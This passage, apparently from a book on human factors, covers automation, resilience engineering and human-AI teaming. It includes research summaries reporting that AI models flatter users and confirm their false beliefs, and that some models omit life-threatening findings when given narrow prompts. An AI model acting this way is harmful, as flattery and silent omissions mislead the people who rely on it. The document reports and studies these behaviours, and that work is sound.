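A companion guide, NUREG-0700, covers details such as displays, alarms, controls, computerised procedures and the interface to automation. The NRC told its reviewers they could use it as a checklist. Reviewers can use it to find an unreadable label, but a control room that passes every item may still be confusing to work in, so NUREG-0711 also calls for testing the complete system with crews handling realistic scenarios in a simulator.

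Such trials are better at revealing serious design faults than at proving safety. If eight crews all handle a scenario correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31% at 95% confidence, since 0.69⁸ is about 0.05. The reviewers therefore also have to consider how the crews succeeded and whether any came close to failing.

### Digital control rooms

In a traditional control room, operators walk along panels several metres long, and colleagues can tell roughly what someone is doing by where that person is standing. In a digital one, operators sit at screens and have to know which display to open. They walk less, but their colleagues can no longer see what they are working on. Designers often add a large shared display to make up for this.

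Computerised procedures change the crew's roles further. With paper procedures, a supervisor typically reads out each step, an operator finds the reading and reports it, and the supervisor decides what comes next. The simplest computerised versions only put the text on a screen. More advanced ones show the live reading beside each step and check whether the plant meets the step's condition. The most advanced can also carry out steps once the supervisor approves.

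The supervisor can then complete a procedure with little help. This is quicker and avoids misheard numbers, but the spoken exchange also let everyone else follow what was going on and object. An operator who no longer has to find readings may use the time to watch the rest of the plant, or may lose track of it. The Halden experiment by Jamieson and Skraaning, described earlier, found signs of both.

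A procedure system that marks a step "done" once it has sent a command repeats the fault of the lamp at Three Mile Island. That fault suggests the system should show the command, the measured position of the valve and, if possible, an independent effect such as the temperature of the pipe. When these disagree, the crew can see that something is wrong before they know the cause.

### Fast actions and slow decisions

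Nuclear plants automate the actions that must happen within seconds and leave operators most of the decisions that can wait. At Three Mile Island, the reactor shut itself down after eight seconds, before anyone could have read the alarms. Shutdown is also easy to automate, because engineers can define the conditions for it in advance and it is nearly always safe. An unnecessary shutdown costs money and puts some strain on the equipment, but a late one could destroy the plant.

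Later decisions depend on which equipment still works and on combinations of faults that no designer listed. Crews also have more time to make them, because the heat from radioactive decay falls from about 6% of the reactor's power before shutdown to between 1% and 2% within an hour. A crew that keeps the core covered with water at first therefore has an easier job afterwards. Designers commonly aim for plants that need no human action for the first 10 to 30 minutes of an accident.

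Three Mile Island shows that this division is not enough on its own, because the automation started the emergency pumps correctly and people stopped them. Removing operators' power to stop a safety system would prevent this error, but it would also keep them from correcting a system that started by mistake or was making things worse. The symptom-based procedures are a compromise that lets the crew stop the pumps only when the readings meet set conditions.

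### Small reactors, small crews and AI

Some newer reactors are small enough to cool themselves for a long time without pumps or operators, and their developers argue that these reactors need fewer staff. The NRC's staffing table requires four licensed operators per shift at a conventional site with one reactor running. In 2021 the NRC accepted a plan by NuScale, an American developer, for three operators to run up to twelve small reactors from one control room, without a separate technical adviser.

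Whether three are enough depends largely on how often several reactors need attention at once. If each of the twelve had one unplanned event a year, at random times, a second event would begin within an hour of another only about once in 66 years. But an earthquake or a grid failure could affect all twelve together, so a convincing staffing test has to include such shared causes.

Remote operation goes further by taking the operator out of the building. The NRC's traditional rules require a licensed operator at the controls whenever a reactor is running, which makes little sense for a very small reactor at a mine or a remote settlement. In October 2024 the NRC proposed rules that would base staffing on what people at a particular plant have to do, with a simpler operator licence for plants that do not depend on human action to limit an accident. An executive order in May 2025 then required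 the agency to overhaul its regulations within 18 months. A remote operator may lose the connection just when something goes wrong, so the reactor has to be able to shut down and cool itself without help. If it can, the strongest reason for keeping someone in the building is to deal with problems that the safety analysis missed.

The NRC's 2023 plan for AI described four levels based on how much the software does without a person, from offering people information to deciding and acting alone. In 2024, the Canadian, British and American regulators jointly advised developers to build on existing nuclear safety practice and to plan for how people would work with the AI system.

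A plant might use an AI assistant to suggest diagnoses, as a successor to the technical adviser. The assistant could compare hundreds of readings in the time the crew at Three Mile Island needed for one, and might have connected the hot pipe with the falling pressure. But if it had treated the signal to close the valve as proof that the valve had closed, it would have made the crew's mistake faster and given them another reason to believe the valve was closed. Before relying on the assistant for a second opinion, the plant would have to test it with false and missing readings, and check whether crews still question a diagnosis when the assistant's matches their own.

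## Brittle automation and the design of the joint system

An AI assistant might diagnose hundreds of faults correctly and still be misled by a lamp like the one at Three Mile Island. Engineers call a system *brittle* if its performance falls sharply in conditions its design did not cover. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, 1997) lists four causes: designers cannot anticipate every situation, they may deliberately simplify the task to save time or money, they may wrongly predict how the system will behave, and someone may build it incorrectly. The usual safeguard is to have a person make the final decision, but how well this works depends partly on what the person was doing beforehand.

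### The technician as data collector

In 1987 Emilie Roth, Kevin Bennett and David Woods described how technicians used an expert system to diagnose faults in electromechanical equipment. The system chose the tests, the technicians carried them out and typed in the results, and the system worked towards a diagnosis.

This worked well when a case followed the path the designers expected, but many cases did not. Some instructions were ambiguous, technicians sometimes entered a wrong result, and some faults were outside the system's knowledge. The technicians then had to work out for themselves that the system was on the wrong track. Those who formed their own ideas about the fault and steered the system generally did better than those who just answered its questions. However, they may have been better technicians to begin with, since nobody randomly assigned them to be active or passive.

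Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker explain in *The ironies of human factors* why such systems get stuck. A conventional program has a set of internal states and rules for handling each permitted input. If the user enters something else, the program may do nothing or return to a default state. If it misinterprets the entry, it may end up in a state nobody anticipated. The user therefore has to act like a machine too, choosing from a fixed set of responses.

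*Cognitive Technologies* (Woods, 1985) had already criticised this way of using expert systems. Designers concentrated on building a machine that was usually right, and left the user to collect its data and filter out its bad answers. If the user is responsible for the outcome but can only accept or reject the machine's answers, he may end up rejecting all of them or not daring to reject any. Woods quotes a complaint about software for designing computer chips. The program laid out the chip but left five wires for the engineer to connect. He did not know why the program had put anything where it did, so he had to rethink the problem from the beginning.

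### A poor route across Texas

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) had 30 airline pilots replan four flights around bad weather. Ten pilots sketched their own routes on a map while the computer calculated fuel, arrival times and altitudes. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. For the last ten, the computer suggested a route as soon as the case began, and they could also use the other tools.

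On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer automatically suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms. It treated the weather forecast as certain, so it did not account for the chance that the storms would merge. A western route was better. The table compares this flight with the first one, on which the computer's route was acceptable.

| Pilots out of 10 | Sketching only | Suggestion on request | Automatic suggestion |
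|---|---|---|---|
| First flight: chose the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| First flight: worked out routes in more than one direction | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Texas flight: worked out routes in more than one direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Texas flight: chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |

On the first flight, the suggestions narrowed the pilots' search. Pilots who sketched their own routes had to choose each leg, and one choice led them to zoom in where the direct route passed close to the storm. Several then wondered what would happen if the forecast was wrong, and chose a route further away. Most of the pilots who didn't sketch looked at the computer's route on a map of the whole country and thought it looked fine.

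Over Texas, pilots who got the automatic suggestion explored more than anyone else, so a narrower search can't explain what happened there. Several worked out the western route but rejected it only because they saw moderate turbulence on its last third. They then fell back on the computer's suggestion without considering how uncertain the weather around it was. One of them said afterwards that he would prefer the western route. Layton and colleagues thought "overreliance" was too shallow an explanation because these pilots had not accepted the suggestion blindly.

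The difference between one pilot in ten and four in ten could easily be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.30). Smith concluded from the results for the pilots and 27 airline dispatchers that an early suggestion can strongly influence people to make a poor decision when the computer is wrong.

The computer's suggestions also prevented some mistakes, so taking them away would have replaced some errors with others. On another flight, four of the ten sketching pilots chose a southern route with headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel. Nineteen of the 20 pilots who could get suggestions went north. Over Texas, one sketching pilot went all the way around the storm and used 24% more fuel than the western route would have.

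### Judging the combination

In 1983 Hollnagel and Woods proposed treating people and machines as one *joint cognitive system*. They defined a cognitive system as one that pursues goals and uses knowledge of itself and its surroundings to plan and change its actions. Designers should judge the system by how well the person and machine perform together. Testing them separately can't measure this because, as Dekker and Woods argued, the machine changes the person's work.

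A pair can even do worse than the machine alone. Suppose a machine solves 900 of 1,000 cases correctly, and a user who rejects its answer finds the right one 70% of the time. If he rejects 60 of the 100 wrong answers and 90 of the 900 right ones, he has to solve 150 cases himself and gets 105 right. Together they solve

810 + 105 = 915 cases

If he recognises only 30 of the wrong answers, he solves 84 of the 120 cases he takes over. The total is then 894, six fewer than the machine would have solved alone. Helping him spot errors could therefore improve the results even if the machine got no better.

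It is less clear where the joint system ends. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) objects that standard models of automation assume one person working with one machine, whereas several teams and many machines may respond to a wildfire or a pandemic. The flight-planning experiment has the same limitation, because it left out the dispatchers and air traffic controllers who help replan real flights. But a designer who keeps widening the system will eventually have too much to test, and the theory has no rule for where to stop.

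### Designing for the edge of competence

The joint-system approach has three main consequences for design. The first is that people should be able to see what the machine is doing, including what it assumes and how close it is to its limits. The flight planner could have shown that its route depended on the forecast being exactly right, and the Boeing 747SP autopilot described earlier could have shown how close it was to its limit. A confidence score only partly meets this need. Woods noted that such scores often only rank the options, but users may read them as measurements and think an option scored 0.8 is twice as likely as one scored 0.4.

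People also need to be able to redirect the machine without taking over the whole job. The flight planner allowed this to some extent. When pilots told it to accept light turbulence and rain, it suggested the western route.

Designers should plan for cases the machine handles badly. Layton and colleagues suggested showing the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots would have to compare them, and warning pilots when a route passed too close to developing weather. But they admitted that pilots might fixate on the routes offered and miss a better one. Warnings would also bring back the problem of false alarms.

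Planning for such cases is difficult even for people who study them. Layton and colleagues had expected automatic suggestions to make pilots think less about uncertainty, but had not realised this would affect the first flight. They recommend that designers predict in detail what users will do in many scenarios, then test the design with real users.

### A nearly full intensive care unit

No set of test cases covers everything. *Resilience engineering*, which became a field of its own in the mid-2000s, studies how organisations keep working through events they did not plan for. Hollnagel describes four abilities they need: responding to events, monitoring what is happening, learning from experience and anticipating what may happen.

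In 2018 Woods proposed a theory of *graceful extensibility*, a unit's ability to extend its capacity when demands reach its limits instead of collapsing. A unit can be a person, a machine, a team or a hospital. Each can handle only a limited range of demands, and sooner or later something will exceed that range. No unit can keep enough in reserve to deal with this alone, so it has to get extra capacity from elsewhere. A unit is *saturated* when it has nothing left to respond with.

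Take an intensive care unit with 12 staffed beds, where two patients arrive on an average day and stay for four days. If the unit never filled up, it would have an average of *a* = 2 × 4 = 8 patients. If patients arrive at random and go elsewhere when all *c* beds are full, a standard formula gives the share who find no bed:

share turned away = (*a*ᶜ / *c*!) / (1 + *a* + *a*² / 2! + … + *a*ᶜ / *c*!)

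| Arrivals per day | Staffed beds | Share turned away | Patients turned away in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 5.1% | 3 |
| 2.5 | 12 | 12.0% | 9 |
| 2.5 | 14 | 5.7% | 4 |

A 25% increase in arrivals triples the number of patients turned away. But average occupancy rises only from 63% to 73%, so a manager who watches the average may think there is plenty of room. If the unit can borrow two beds from the surgical recovery ward, it turns away about four patients a month instead of nine.

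The manager has to ask for help before the unit is full. If a patient arrives every two hours during a surge and it takes six hours to find staff for another bed, three more patients will arrive in the meantime. So the manager has to ask while at least three beds are still free, and earlier than that in case patients arrive faster than expected.

Borrowing beds also uses up the recovery ward's reserve. Its managers may refuse to lend them if the hospital judges them only on how many operations go ahead, so the hospital needs to agree in advance who can ask for beds and who bears the resulting losses. In a flu epidemic the recovery ward may be short of nurses too, so help may have to come from another hospital. The formula also assumes that the unit works the same way however full it is, but according to Woods's theory, units behave differently near saturation. For example, nurses might shorten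 handovers or discharge patients early, and some of those patients might come back.

### Can anyone test the theory?

The theory of graceful extensibility easily explains accidents after they have happened. If a hospital copes with a surge, the theory can credit its capacity to adapt, and if it doesn't, the theory can call it brittle. The claim that every unit will eventually face surprises beyond its range is also almost impossible to refute. To test the theory, researchers have to measure a hospital's capacity to adapt before the surge.

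Researchers could record how long several hospitals take to open five extra beds in an unannounced exercise, then see which of them cope best with the next epidemic. The theory predicts that hospitals that get outside help quickly will do better than others with the same average occupancy. Hollnagel's Resilience Assessment Grid, a set of questions about his four abilities, is easier to use, but it mostly records what people think of their own organisation, which they may never have seen under severe strain. Much of the research consists of case studies, which can show how people adapted but not how often adapting helped.

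Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer who co-edited an early book on resilience engineering, argued in 2020 that Hollnagel had misrepresented conventional safety engineering when he contrasted it with his own approach. Some of resilience engineering's advice is indeed old, since engineers provided spare capacity and backup systems long before anyone called it resilience.

Hollnagel and Dekker criticize human factors as a whole. They argue that actual work always differs from the work designers imagine, and that people make up the difference by varying what they do. In a situation that no one foresaw when writing a procedure, breaking it can be safer than following it. Yet *The ironies of human factors* argues that specialists in the field design for an imaginary worker who follows instructions until the plan fails and then becomes creative. The paper suggests asking real workers what gets in their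 way and why it makes sense to them to work as they do.

This is a good argument against judging a procedure only by whether people follow it, but it doesn't establish how much freedom people should have. The pilot who flew all the way around the Texas storm was also using his own judgement. Hollnagel and Dekker want to keep variability "within acceptable limits", so someone has to set those limits, and the paper gives little guidance on how to do it.

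### Hidden edges in AI systems

AI assistants accept almost any request, so they rarely get stuck the way the technicians' expert system did. But it can be hard to tell where their competence ends. In June 2025 researchers at Apple tested AI models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. As the researchers added disks, accuracy eventually fell to zero, although the rules stayed the same. Critics replied that the models may have run out of space to write down the moves, since the puzzle takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for *n* disks, or 32,767 for 15. They also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the study had no solution. The test may therefore have caused part of the apparent collapse, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

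A less obvious problem can occur in easier tasks. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four models 64 written radiology cases. Each described a lump in the lung and a separate dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung pressing on the heart. When Shin asked for all significant findings, the models reported the dangerous one almost every time. When he asked instead for a detailed work-up of the lump, GPT-4o mentioned the dangerous finding in 8% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

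The models were partly following instructions, and a doctor might reasonably want a short answer about the lump. But few doctors would want that answer to leave out a life-threatening condition. A test that scored only the work-up could give full marks to a model that left it out, and nothing in the model's answer would warn the user that something was missing.

The evidence is still limited. Shin built the cases from templates and had other language models judge most of the answers. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and one of the seven models in the wider study reliably reported dangers even when the instruction was narrow. The effect was weaker in driving scenarios, where the hazards were more obvious. The results do not show how often models omit such findings in hospitals, but they give hospitals a reason to test whether models report dangers they were not asked about.

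Shin also had a separate model look for anything important that the first had left out. It found every omission in 24 scenarios. Even if all 24 contained an omission, the second model's true miss rate could be as high as 12% at 95% confidence. A hospital would also need to check how many harmless findings the second model adds, because a doctor who has to read too many may start to skip its reports.

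## Automation as a team member and how it communicates

A good colleague knows which findings can wait when a doctor is busy with something more urgent. Since the early 2000s, researchers have asked what automation would have to do to work with people this way.

### Four requirements for working together

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, named two requirements: users must be able to see what the automation is doing and to redirect it easily. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"*, derived four requirements from how people coordinate with each other.

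The first is an *agreement to work together*, usually unspoken, which they call the Basic Compact. People put some short-term goals of their own aside for a shared one, correct misunderstandings when they notice them, and tell the others if they have to drop out. In 1995 the GPS antenna cable on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* frayed. The autopilot switched to estimating the ship's position without correcting for wind and tide, and nothing prominent on the bridge showed the change. The officers kept following the position on their display until the ship ran aground off Nantucket, several miles off course. They would have expected a human navigator to tell them about the lost signal, so they took the lack of a warning to mean that all was well.

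Team members also need to *predict each other*, because each plans around what the others will do. Skilled teams learn to do this through long experience together, while organisations with high staff turnover rely on fixed procedures instead. The pilot at Bangalore could not predict that choosing a lower altitude would put his engines at idle, because this happened only when the plane was near its target altitude. Klein and colleagues point out that automation may become harder to predict when it adapts to its user, who may then be reluctant to adapt to it.

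The third requirement is that team members can *direct each other* as conditions change. On the 737 MAX, pilots had to switch off the electric trim to stop MCAS from pushing the nose down, which also disabled the motor they needed to reverse its effect.

A team needs *common ground*, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions its members share. During a US Army exercise, an important event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he did an aide's job and called to check. The display gave everyone the same information but did not show who had taken it in.

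That call took the commander's time, and all coordination takes time or effort. Automation that reported every change would overwhelm people, but without any reports they would discover problems late. Designers usually add an alarm that sounds at a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues argue that such an alarm doesn't adjust to the situation and tends to sound too early or too late. They also thought that no automation then available or foreseeable could enter fully into the kind of agreement people make, and that at best it might one day join a team as a young child or a novice does.

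### A program in the pilot's seat

Klein and colleagues based their requirements on observation and argument. Later experiments tested what happens when a program fills a role on a team. In Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, crews of three communicated by text as they flew a simulated drone to photograph targets. The navigator told the pilot about the next target, the pilot and photographer agreed on a height and speed, and the photographer reported whether the picture was good. If one message came late, the drone could pass the target before the camera was ready.

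Thirty crews flew five missions of up to 40 minutes each. In ten crews, the pilot was a program built on a model of human thought and memory. Another ten had a novice pilot, and the last ten had an experimenter as pilot, who followed a script for asking questions and passing on information at the right time. The navigators and photographers were novices in every crew.

| Average | Program as pilot | Novice as pilot | Expert as pilot |
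|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Status updates within the crew | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests within the crew | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

The crews with the program scored about as well as those with a novice, and the difference between them could be chance (*p* = 0.18). But the comparison makes the program look better than it was. In four of its 50 missions, it stopped interacting with its crew, and the researchers replaced those scores with statistical estimates. They also gave participants a template for their messages because the program had trouble with ordinary language.

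In development, the program had averaged 889 over 120 test runs with simple software partners, well above what human pilots scored. With people, it averaged 608. A developer who had seen only the test runs would have thought the program was ready to replace a human pilot.

Crews with the program volunteered less information and had to repeat requests more often. Cooke and colleagues conclude that these crews relied on asking for information instead of offering it, but their figures only partly support this. In the first mission, crews with a novice pilot asked about each other's status an average of 14.2 times, compared with 5.5 for crews with the program. By the fifth mission the novice crews asked half as often, presumably because they had learned to share information without being asked. The crews with the program asked about as often as before, and may have found that asking was not worth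 the effort.

The expert's crews also had about four times the novice crews' odds of dealing with a surprise, such as a new target. Some of this advantage came from the expert's better flying, but the script suggests that well-timed messages from one seat also helped two beginners. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a 2026 review, reports that teams with a synthetic member do worse on this kind of shared awareness, and attributes this partly to the program's failure to anticipate. In the 2016 experiment, crews with the program also did worse than novice crews on surprises, but the difference was not significant.

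People's expectations of a machine may also change how they behave. In an earlier experiment, Cooke's group told half of 20 crews that their pilot was a program, although all the pilots were people. Those crews liked the pilot more and made 696 suggestions to each other, compared with 511 in the other crews. The researchers read the extra suggestions as a wish to control the machine. That reading is weak because the average difference was not significant (*p* = 0.45). When asked afterwards, 90% of those who had been told the pilot was a program said they had suspected it was human, though the question may have prompted that answer.

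Other tasks suit programs better. *Who/What is My Teammate?* (McNeese, Schelble and colleagues, 2021) found that in a simulation of emergency management, all-AI teams did best, followed by teams of people and AI, then all-human teams. Members' perceptions of how well their team thought together did not predict how well it performed. So a survey that finds people enjoy working with an AI system can't establish that they work well with it.

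### The argument over the word "teammate"

In 2022 Thomas O'Neill and colleagues reviewed the experiments on human-autonomy teaming. They used the term only where people and machines depend on each other, pursue a common goal and have distinct roles, and where the machine has some independence. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* treats their concept as central to the field. It describes a range that starts with people and machines merely working side by side and ends with teaming, which combines close collaboration with a social bond. Few machines in ordinary use would meet that definition.

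The US military was interested in this question because it wanted AI to help plan and command operations. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) concluded that AI would remain unable to operate alone in many complex and novel situations for the foreseeable future, so people would have to manage it carefully. The committee also acknowledged that the meaning of "goal alignment" within a team was unclear. *'Human-AI Teaming' – Review of the National Academies of Science Report* gives the example of soldiers who are to secure a position once pilots have destroyed a target. If the enemy has already abandoned the target, both groups' tasks change although the mission does not. An AI system that kept following its original orders would then fail the team.

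Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objects to calling machines teammates because a program can't answer for a mistake as a person can. If a hospital says that "the human-AI team" missed a diagnosis, it is harder to see that a company sold the software, a manager bought it and a doctor relied on it. He would rather designers build powerful tools that people control. The label can also put too much blame on the person nearest the accident. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* cites Elish's warning that people are ultimately accountable, and take most of the blame, even when the system was badly designed.

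The National Academies reply that designing AI to work well as a teammate makes it more human-centred, because designers can draw on more than three decades of research on human teams. Teams can have ranks, as flight crews do, and *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* offers a compromise in which the AI system is clearly subordinate and the person keeps the critical decisions and final responsibility.

This reply defends the research well but does not answer Shneiderman's point about responsibility. Designers can use all four of Klein's requirements without calling the product a teammate, and a company can write down who is responsible for what whichever word it uses. Users may not take the label very seriously. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review, reports that people tend to regard AI as subordinate and often find working with it less meaningful and motivating than working with another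 person.

### Patient and impatient automation

How automation communicates can matter almost as much as what it communicates. Miller recalls complaining in 2000 that adaptive interfaces behaved like small children, who interrupt a conversation to show what they can do and keep going long after others have lost interest. He called for human-computer *etiquette*, the conventions people use to read intent into behaviour.

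In 2004 Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Miller published an experiment on one such convention. Sixteen people, some of them pilots, steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand. An automated aid monitored the engines and, when it detected a possible fault, advised them which readings to check. The aid gave correct advice on either 6 or 8 out of 10 faults.

The experimenters also varied how patiently the automation communicated. The patient version gave a five-second warning before its advice, kept silent if the person was already making the check, and waited until they had finished one query before proposing another. The impatient version gave no warning, told people to do what they were already doing, and urged them on to the next query too soon.

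People diagnosed more faults correctly with the more reliable aid (*p* < 0.01) and with the patient one (*p* < 0.05). Those with the patient but less reliable aid did almost as well as those with the impatient but more reliable one, so in this task patience made up for most of a 20-point gap in reliability. The difference between these two results was not significant, but with only 16 people this doesn't prove they were equal. People did best with the aid that was both patient and more reliable.

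Interruption alone may not explain the effect. Four more people received general reminders to check the engines. Some of the reminders interrupted them, but the interruptions made no significant difference. Parasuraman and Miller thought the nagging caused the harm, but four people are too few to rule out a smaller effect of interruption.

This result is attractive to designers because it is often easier to make an aid wait than to make it more accurate. But the participants' trust followed the same pattern as their performance. They trusted the patient aid more, although its patience didn't affect whether its advice was right. The less reliable aid was wrong on 4 faults in 10 and the more reliable one on 2, so people should have trusted the less reliable aid considerably less, even when it was polite. A company could use good manners in an aid to help people work, or to keep them satisfied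 with a product that makes twice as many mistakes.

In a later experiment, *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance*, a rude aid made people more likely to follow the automation. This improved their performance when the aid was 80% reliable and recommended actions, but the rudeness also raised their workload and lowered their confidence in themselves. Perhaps people find it easier to comply when a machine keeps hurrying them. Manners therefore don't have a simple effect on trust, so designers have to measure whether people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice.

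### Agreeable assistants

Unlike the engine aid, an AI assistant can agree with its user, so its manners also include how readily it defers. Deference is a known danger in aviation. Investigators of the 1977 Tenerife disaster, the deadliest accident in aviation history, cited the junior crew's reluctance to challenge the captain. An assistant that agrees with whatever its user believes has the same fault.

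In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues found that AI models endorsed what users said they had done about 50% more often than people did. In experiments, participants who discussed a conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the model's answers as better and trusted it more. A company that trains its models on user ratings therefore risks rewarding flattery.

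Parasuraman and Miller could vary manners and reliability separately, but this may be harder in a language model. In 2025, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to sound warmer and found that this raised their error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warmer models were more likely to confirm a user's false belief, especially when the user seemed sad. The etiquette experiment suggests that people would trust the warmer models more, even though they were less reliable.

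Even with these findings, a useful assistant can be polite. It can wait for a good moment and disagree in polite words. The patient engine aid, for example, did not tell users that a failing engine was fine.

### Do people and AI do better together?

The National Academies say that an effective human-AI team performs better than either the person or the AI system alone. This is a stricter standard than whether AI helps people. In the previous section's worked example, the user solved far more cases with the machine than he would have alone, even when the pair did worse than the machine by itself.

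In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). The combination tended to fall short of that standard when making decisions and did better when creating something, such as a text, though few of the experiments involved creative work.

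The result also depended on who was better at the task. The pair usually did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI system, but worse than the system alone when the system was better. This is probably because the person decides when to follow the system, and someone who is worse at a task is often worse at recognising a wrong answer. McNeese's emergency simulation fits this pattern, since the teams without people did best.

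The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, so most of them tested older systems that gave a prediction or a recommendation. Their average result is weak evidence about assistants that can explain, revise and carry out work. Later field experiments have tested these assistants more directly, but mostly by comparing people with and without AI. In a 2025 study of 776 Procter & Gamble professionals working on real product problems, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that individuals with an AI assistant produced solutions about as good as those of two-person teams without one. The same year, Harang Ju and Sinan Aral had more than 2,000 people create advertisements with either another person or an AI agent that could edit the work. People paired with an agent produced more per person and wrote better text, while human pairs produced better images.

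Neither experiment tested the AI system doing the whole job alone, so they can't show whether involving people improved the result. This comparison matters more as agents become able to finish tasks by themselves, because employers then need to know whether a person's changes make the work better or worse.

Even comparing people who use AI with people who work unaided is becoming harder. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks by 16 experienced software developers. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them faster. In early 2026, METR estimated from a new experiment that tasks took developers from the original group 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. METR considered the new figures unreliable because many developers left out tasks they did not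 want to do without AI.

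## Where the older frameworks fit AI assistants and where they fail

The developers who kept tasks out of METR's experiment evidently thought AI helped them. But researchers who applied Bainbridge's argument to AI a few years earlier warned that people could lose time and the ability to catch AI's mistakes. Their evidence came largely from tools of 2022 and 2023, so newer data can show how much of the argument still holds.

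### Two restatements of Bainbridge

In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), Endsley argues that all of Bainbridge's problems apply to AI, and adds five more. She starts from the claim that AI still isn't intelligent enough for many of the jobs people give it, because it performs badly in situations unlike its training data. People therefore have to compensate for its mistakes, which is difficult.

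The more intelligent and adaptive a system is, the less people understand it, because a system that has learned from data has no readable rules and may change after people have got used to it. A more capable system also weakens people's usual protection against losing track, which is to notice that they are unsure and look for more information. Endsley cites a survey of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported more complacency. Users can't see biases from the training data, so they don't know when to distrust a recommendation, and the recommendation becomes the starting point for their own judgement. An assistant that writes fluent prose also removes cues people use to judge information, such as its source, its age and whether other evidence conflicts with it.

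Some of Endsley's examples are out of date. She wrote that ChatGPT could only rephrase the information in its database and predict the next words, which poorly describes systems that now write most of the code at some companies. But the other ironies don't depend on AI being weak, and most of them should get worse as it improves. That prediction is hard to test. To find out whether people compensate less for a more capable assistant, someone would have to give a weaker assistant to one group and a stronger one to a similar group, then count the errors each group caught. She mostly extrapolates from research on older automation.

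*Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) focused more on lost time. It reviewed studies of people using AI, mostly programmers with GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as they typed. It identified four sources of lost productivity and compared each with older automation research.

People using AI spent less time producing work and more time evaluating it, and some programmers said using Copilot felt like proofreading. In one experiment, people with Copilot were more likely to leave their tasks unfinished than people with ordinary autocomplete, and those who finished were no faster. AI also disrupted familiar workflows. Programmers wrote detailed comments to guide Copilot, then had to delete them. Its suggestions also interrupted people. One experienced programmer already knew what to write but stopped to see whether Copilot had suggested something better.

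The fourth source is Wiener's idea of clumsy automation. Copilot fits it because it made easy tasks easier and could make hard ones harder. It did best on small pieces of code but didn't help with dividing a problem into those pieces, which is often the hard part.

### What happened to the lost time

In METR's 2025 trial, AI slowed down developers who had an average of five years' experience with the projects they were working on. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that the slowdown was greater on tasks the developers knew well.

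Since then, many programmers have probably stopped losing time overall when they use AI. In METR's follow-up (2026), 47 newly recruited developers took 4% less time with AI, but the range was from 15% less to 9% more, so AI may have had no effect. However, between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed said they had held some tasks back from the study, so METR thinks the true gain is likely larger.

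Other estimates are much higher and less reliable. In a May 2026 survey by METR, people estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the trial had been about their speed. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that seven staff members saved time by a factor of 1.5 to 13 on tasks they did with an agent, but treated this as an upper limit, partly because using an agent for a task that nobody would have done by hand doesn't save any time.

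The best field evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before someone merges it into the product.

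By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Some of that increase came from changes that affected everyone, so He and colleagues also compared developers who had adopted AI with their coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that adopters opened 1.46 times as many pull requests as they would have without AI. The gain was about 12% when a developer started using AI and grew with use, which may be why short experiments find such small gains.

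This company didn't assign AI at random, and other statistical methods gave smaller effects. The company was also unusually keen on AI and paid for unlimited use. The number of pull requests is a poor measure of useful work, especially once it has become a target. However, the typical pull request got larger during the study, so developers don't seem to have just split their work into smaller pieces.

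### Which of the four sources remain

The predicted shift from producing to evaluating has held up best. Becker and colleagues examined screen recordings and found that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting and reviewing. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took 9% of their time, which is noticeable but far from most of the work.

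At He's company, much of the extra evaluation fell on colleagues. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Combining the reported percentages gives roughly this picture for every 100 pull requests in early 2025:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human review without a comment | 50 | 146 |
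| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

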